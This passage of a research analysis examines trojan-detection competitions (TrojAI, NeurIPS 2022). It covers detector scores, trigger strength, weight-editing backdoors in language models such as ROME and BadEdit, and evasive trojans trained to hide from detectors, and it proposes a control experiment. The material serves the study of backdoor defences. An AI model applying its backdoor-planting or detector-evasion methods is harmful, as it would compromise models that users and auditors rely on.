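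TrojAI's malware and botnet rounds also fit the argument. The PDF and Android malware classifiers were simple feedforward networks, and ICSI scored 0.99 on both. The PDF classifiers had two to seven layers and took 135 numbers describing each file as input. For botnet traffic, NIST arranged the first 784 bytes of each network session as a 28-by-28 image and trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 networks. These image classifiers have many millions of weights, and ICSI's score fell to 0.72.

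But the botnet round also had far fewer labelled models. To isolate the effect of capacity, an experiment would have to vary the network's size while keeping the numbers of features and labelled models the same.

### Triggers that almost always work

Organisers generally wanted trojans that worked nearly every time. The original language models in round 19 had attack success rates above 95%, and the NeurIPS evasive track required more than 97%. The triggers that Huster and colleagues planted in their clothing classifiers worked on essentially every image.

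Some inversion methods depend on the trigger working on nearly every image. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest pattern that gives more than 99% of images the target label. An attacker's trigger that worked on only 70% of images would fall short of this threshold. The search would have to strengthen the pattern, perhaps by enlarging it, which would make it harder to distinguish from the patterns found for clean labels. ODSCAN accepts a lower success rate of 60%.

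In the evaluation teams' tests, less reliable trojans hurt some detectors badly in round 19 but made little difference to most in round 15.

Weak trojans may also help explain the low scores in NIST's August 2024 round on Windows malware. The models in that round identified which packer, a program that compresses or disguises other programs, had produced a piece of malware. The trigger was an extra section of arbitrary bytes in the file. Reese and colleagues say only that it made a trojaned model "more likely" to name a packer called UPX. The models' architecture is another possible explanation, since it read a program's raw bytes, unlike the architectures in earlier malware rounds.

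### Trojans planted by training

The NeurIPS trojans and most of those in TrojAI came from training on altered data, but an attacker can instead edit a model's weights directly. Reese and colleagues describe Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method that treats part of a language model as a store that returns a value for each key. The key is a list of numbers that represents a subject, and the value determines the model's output about that subject.

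In simplified form, if *W* is a weight matrix, *k* is the key and *v* is the value that the attacker wants, the edited matrix is

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ/(*k*ᵀ*k*).

The edited matrix *W*′ maps *k* to *v* and gives the same result as *W* for inputs at right angles to *k*. For example, suppose *W* has rows (0.2, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.1), and the key *k* is (1, 0). *W* maps this key to (0.2, 0.5). To change that value to (0.9, 0.5), the edit only has to replace the 0.2 in the matrix with 0.9. The input (0, 1) still gives (0.4, 0.1).

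An attack called BadEdit uses this idea to plant trojans with only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. In tests on language models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, its success rate was often close to 100%, with negligible loss of performance on clean inputs.

A weight classifier that has learned from trojans planted by training might not recognise such an edit. A defender who had the original model could subtract its weights, and a change confined to a few matrices and directions should then stand out. In BadEdit's text-generation tests, the planted output was one specific word. If that word is a single token, BAIT would have no continuation to score.

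Reese and colleagues also describe trojans, planted by a related editing method, that respond to a topic such as computer science instead of a fixed phrase. PICCOLO and DBS, which search for particular words, might still find one that strongly suggests the topic, but there would be no fixed trigger to reconstruct.

### Trojans tested against other detectors

Organisers checked that their trojans were hard to detect, but could test them only against detectors they already had. Before round 17, NIST tried existing detection methods on its Android malware classifiers. The best method, a classifier trained on gradients, had an AUROC of 0.87 overall and 0.62 against one type of attack. ICSI's detector, which used weight statistics, then scored 0.99 in the round.

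The evasive track at NeurIPS 2022 had a similar gap, because its detectors used only a network's outputs and entrants gained nothing by hiding the traces that trojans left in the weights. Mazeika and colleagues scored each entry by the highest AUROC among three detectors: MNTD, a check of accuracy on clean images, and a test that inserted random triggers. Standard trojans scored 0.941, the organisers' own evasive trojans 0.739 and NJUST's trojans 0.526. The Indiana team then ranked all the final-round networks correctly with a classifier that used the weights.

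### Could the winners have detected extra training?

The trojaned networks in the NeurIPS detection track may have been trained for longer than the clean ones. Mazeika and colleagues made each trojaned network by fine-tuning a clean one, but they do not say whether the clean networks in the dataset also received further training. If not, a classifier that reads weights could have learned to recognise the extra training rather than the trojans.

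*How Hard Is Trojan Detection in DNNs?*, the organisers' companion paper, describes how they planted these trojans. According to *论文阅读笔记*, a set of Chinese reading notes on the paper, the organisers first trained a new collection of clean networks as starting points for the trojaned ones. This suggests that the comparison networks received only this first stage of training, but the notes do not include this detail.

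The contest's ban on using a network's batch counter is another hint, since the counter could help a detector only if clean and trojaned networks had different counts. But mmazeika's post gives the counter only as an example, without describing the loophole the participant had found.

Even a slight effect of extra training could be enough to reveal a trojaned network. If it lowered one statistic of a layer by half the standard deviation across clean networks, that statistic alone would give an AUROC of only 0.64. If 50 independent statistics all shifted by this much, a classifier that combined them could reach 0.99.

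The organisers' attempt to hide the trojans may also have left a trace. According to *论文阅读笔记*, the training loss has three parts:

*L* = *L*_task + *L*_trojan + *L*_evasion.

The first part of the training objective rewards accuracy on ordinary images, and the second rewards a trigger that works. The third includes a penalty for moving away from the clean starting network, in both its parameters and its outputs. This penalty keeps the changes small, but it also tends to make different trojaned networks change in similar ways. A logistic regression on summary statistics of the parameters then finds the trojans easily.

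To remedy this, the companion paper added another penalty that pushes each network's summary statistics in its own random direction. If four trojaned networks all change two statistics by (0.3, 0.4), a classifier can learn the pattern. If they instead change by (0.3, 0.4), (−0.3, −0.4), (0.4, −0.3) and (−0.4, 0.3), each change is just as large, but the changes average to zero, leaving no common shift.

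Mazeika and colleagues do not mention this remedy when describing the detection track's networks, and they say they left it out of their baseline for the evasive track. The detection track's trojans may therefore have kept their coordinated changes. If so, Exness's winning method, a simple regression on statistics of each layer, would have been well suited to finding them. This method closely resembles the logistic regression in the companion paper, which Exness's Pavel Pleskov co-authored.

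A remark by one of the paper's reviewers supports this suspicion. *论文阅读笔记* quotes the reviewer as saying that standard trojans evaded the logistic regression even better than evasive ones did, and that the paper did not explain why. Standard trojaned networks learn the trojan while training from scratch, so they have no second stage. If the reviewer was right, the evasive networks' most visible trace probably came from the second stage or its penalties rather than the trojan itself. This is an inference from a single remark, not an experimental result.

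Exness's AUROC of 0.997 in the final round does not rule it out, because NJUST's method may also have started from clean networks and trained them further. Entrants in the evasive track received clean networks and could use any training procedure.

Other datasets provide better evidence that trojans leave real traces in weights. NIST used one training recipe for its final set of PDF malware classifiers and made the trojaned ones by changing the training data. ICSI still scored 0.99 on them. Huster and colleagues trained all their clothing classifiers from scratch, with no second stage for the trojaned ones, and the sorted version of their method still detected the trojans.

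The linear method's results on the NeurIPS networks also rule out the simplest form of the confound, in which extra training makes all the weights in a tensor larger by the same percentage. The method divides each tensor by its standard deviation, which removes any such difference. It could still detect a change in the shape of the weights' distribution, such as a few weights growing much more than the rest.

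A control experiment could separate the two explanations. The organisers would fine-tune clean networks for as many steps as the trojaned ones, with the same penalties and triggered images, but with every image labelled correctly. An existing detector would then score the original clean networks, the fine-tuned clean networks and the trojaned networks without retraining. The table shows the AUROCs to expect from a detector that responds to only one of the two differences.

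| Comparison | Detects only the trojan | Detects only the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean and trojaned | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary clean and further-trained clean | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Further-trained clean and trojaned | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The contest made only the first comparison, which cannot distinguish the two detectors. A second control group, fine-tuned without the penalties, would show whether the extra steps or the penalties were responsible.

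Extra training could still be a useful warning sign, because an attacker has to alter a public model to plant a trojan in it, but people who fine-tune public models for honest reasons alter them too. If 10 of 1,000 fine-tuned models had trojans, a detector of extra training would flag all 1,000. The detector would be more informative for a buyer who expected an unaltered copy of a public model, but that buyer could find any alteration by comparing the two files.
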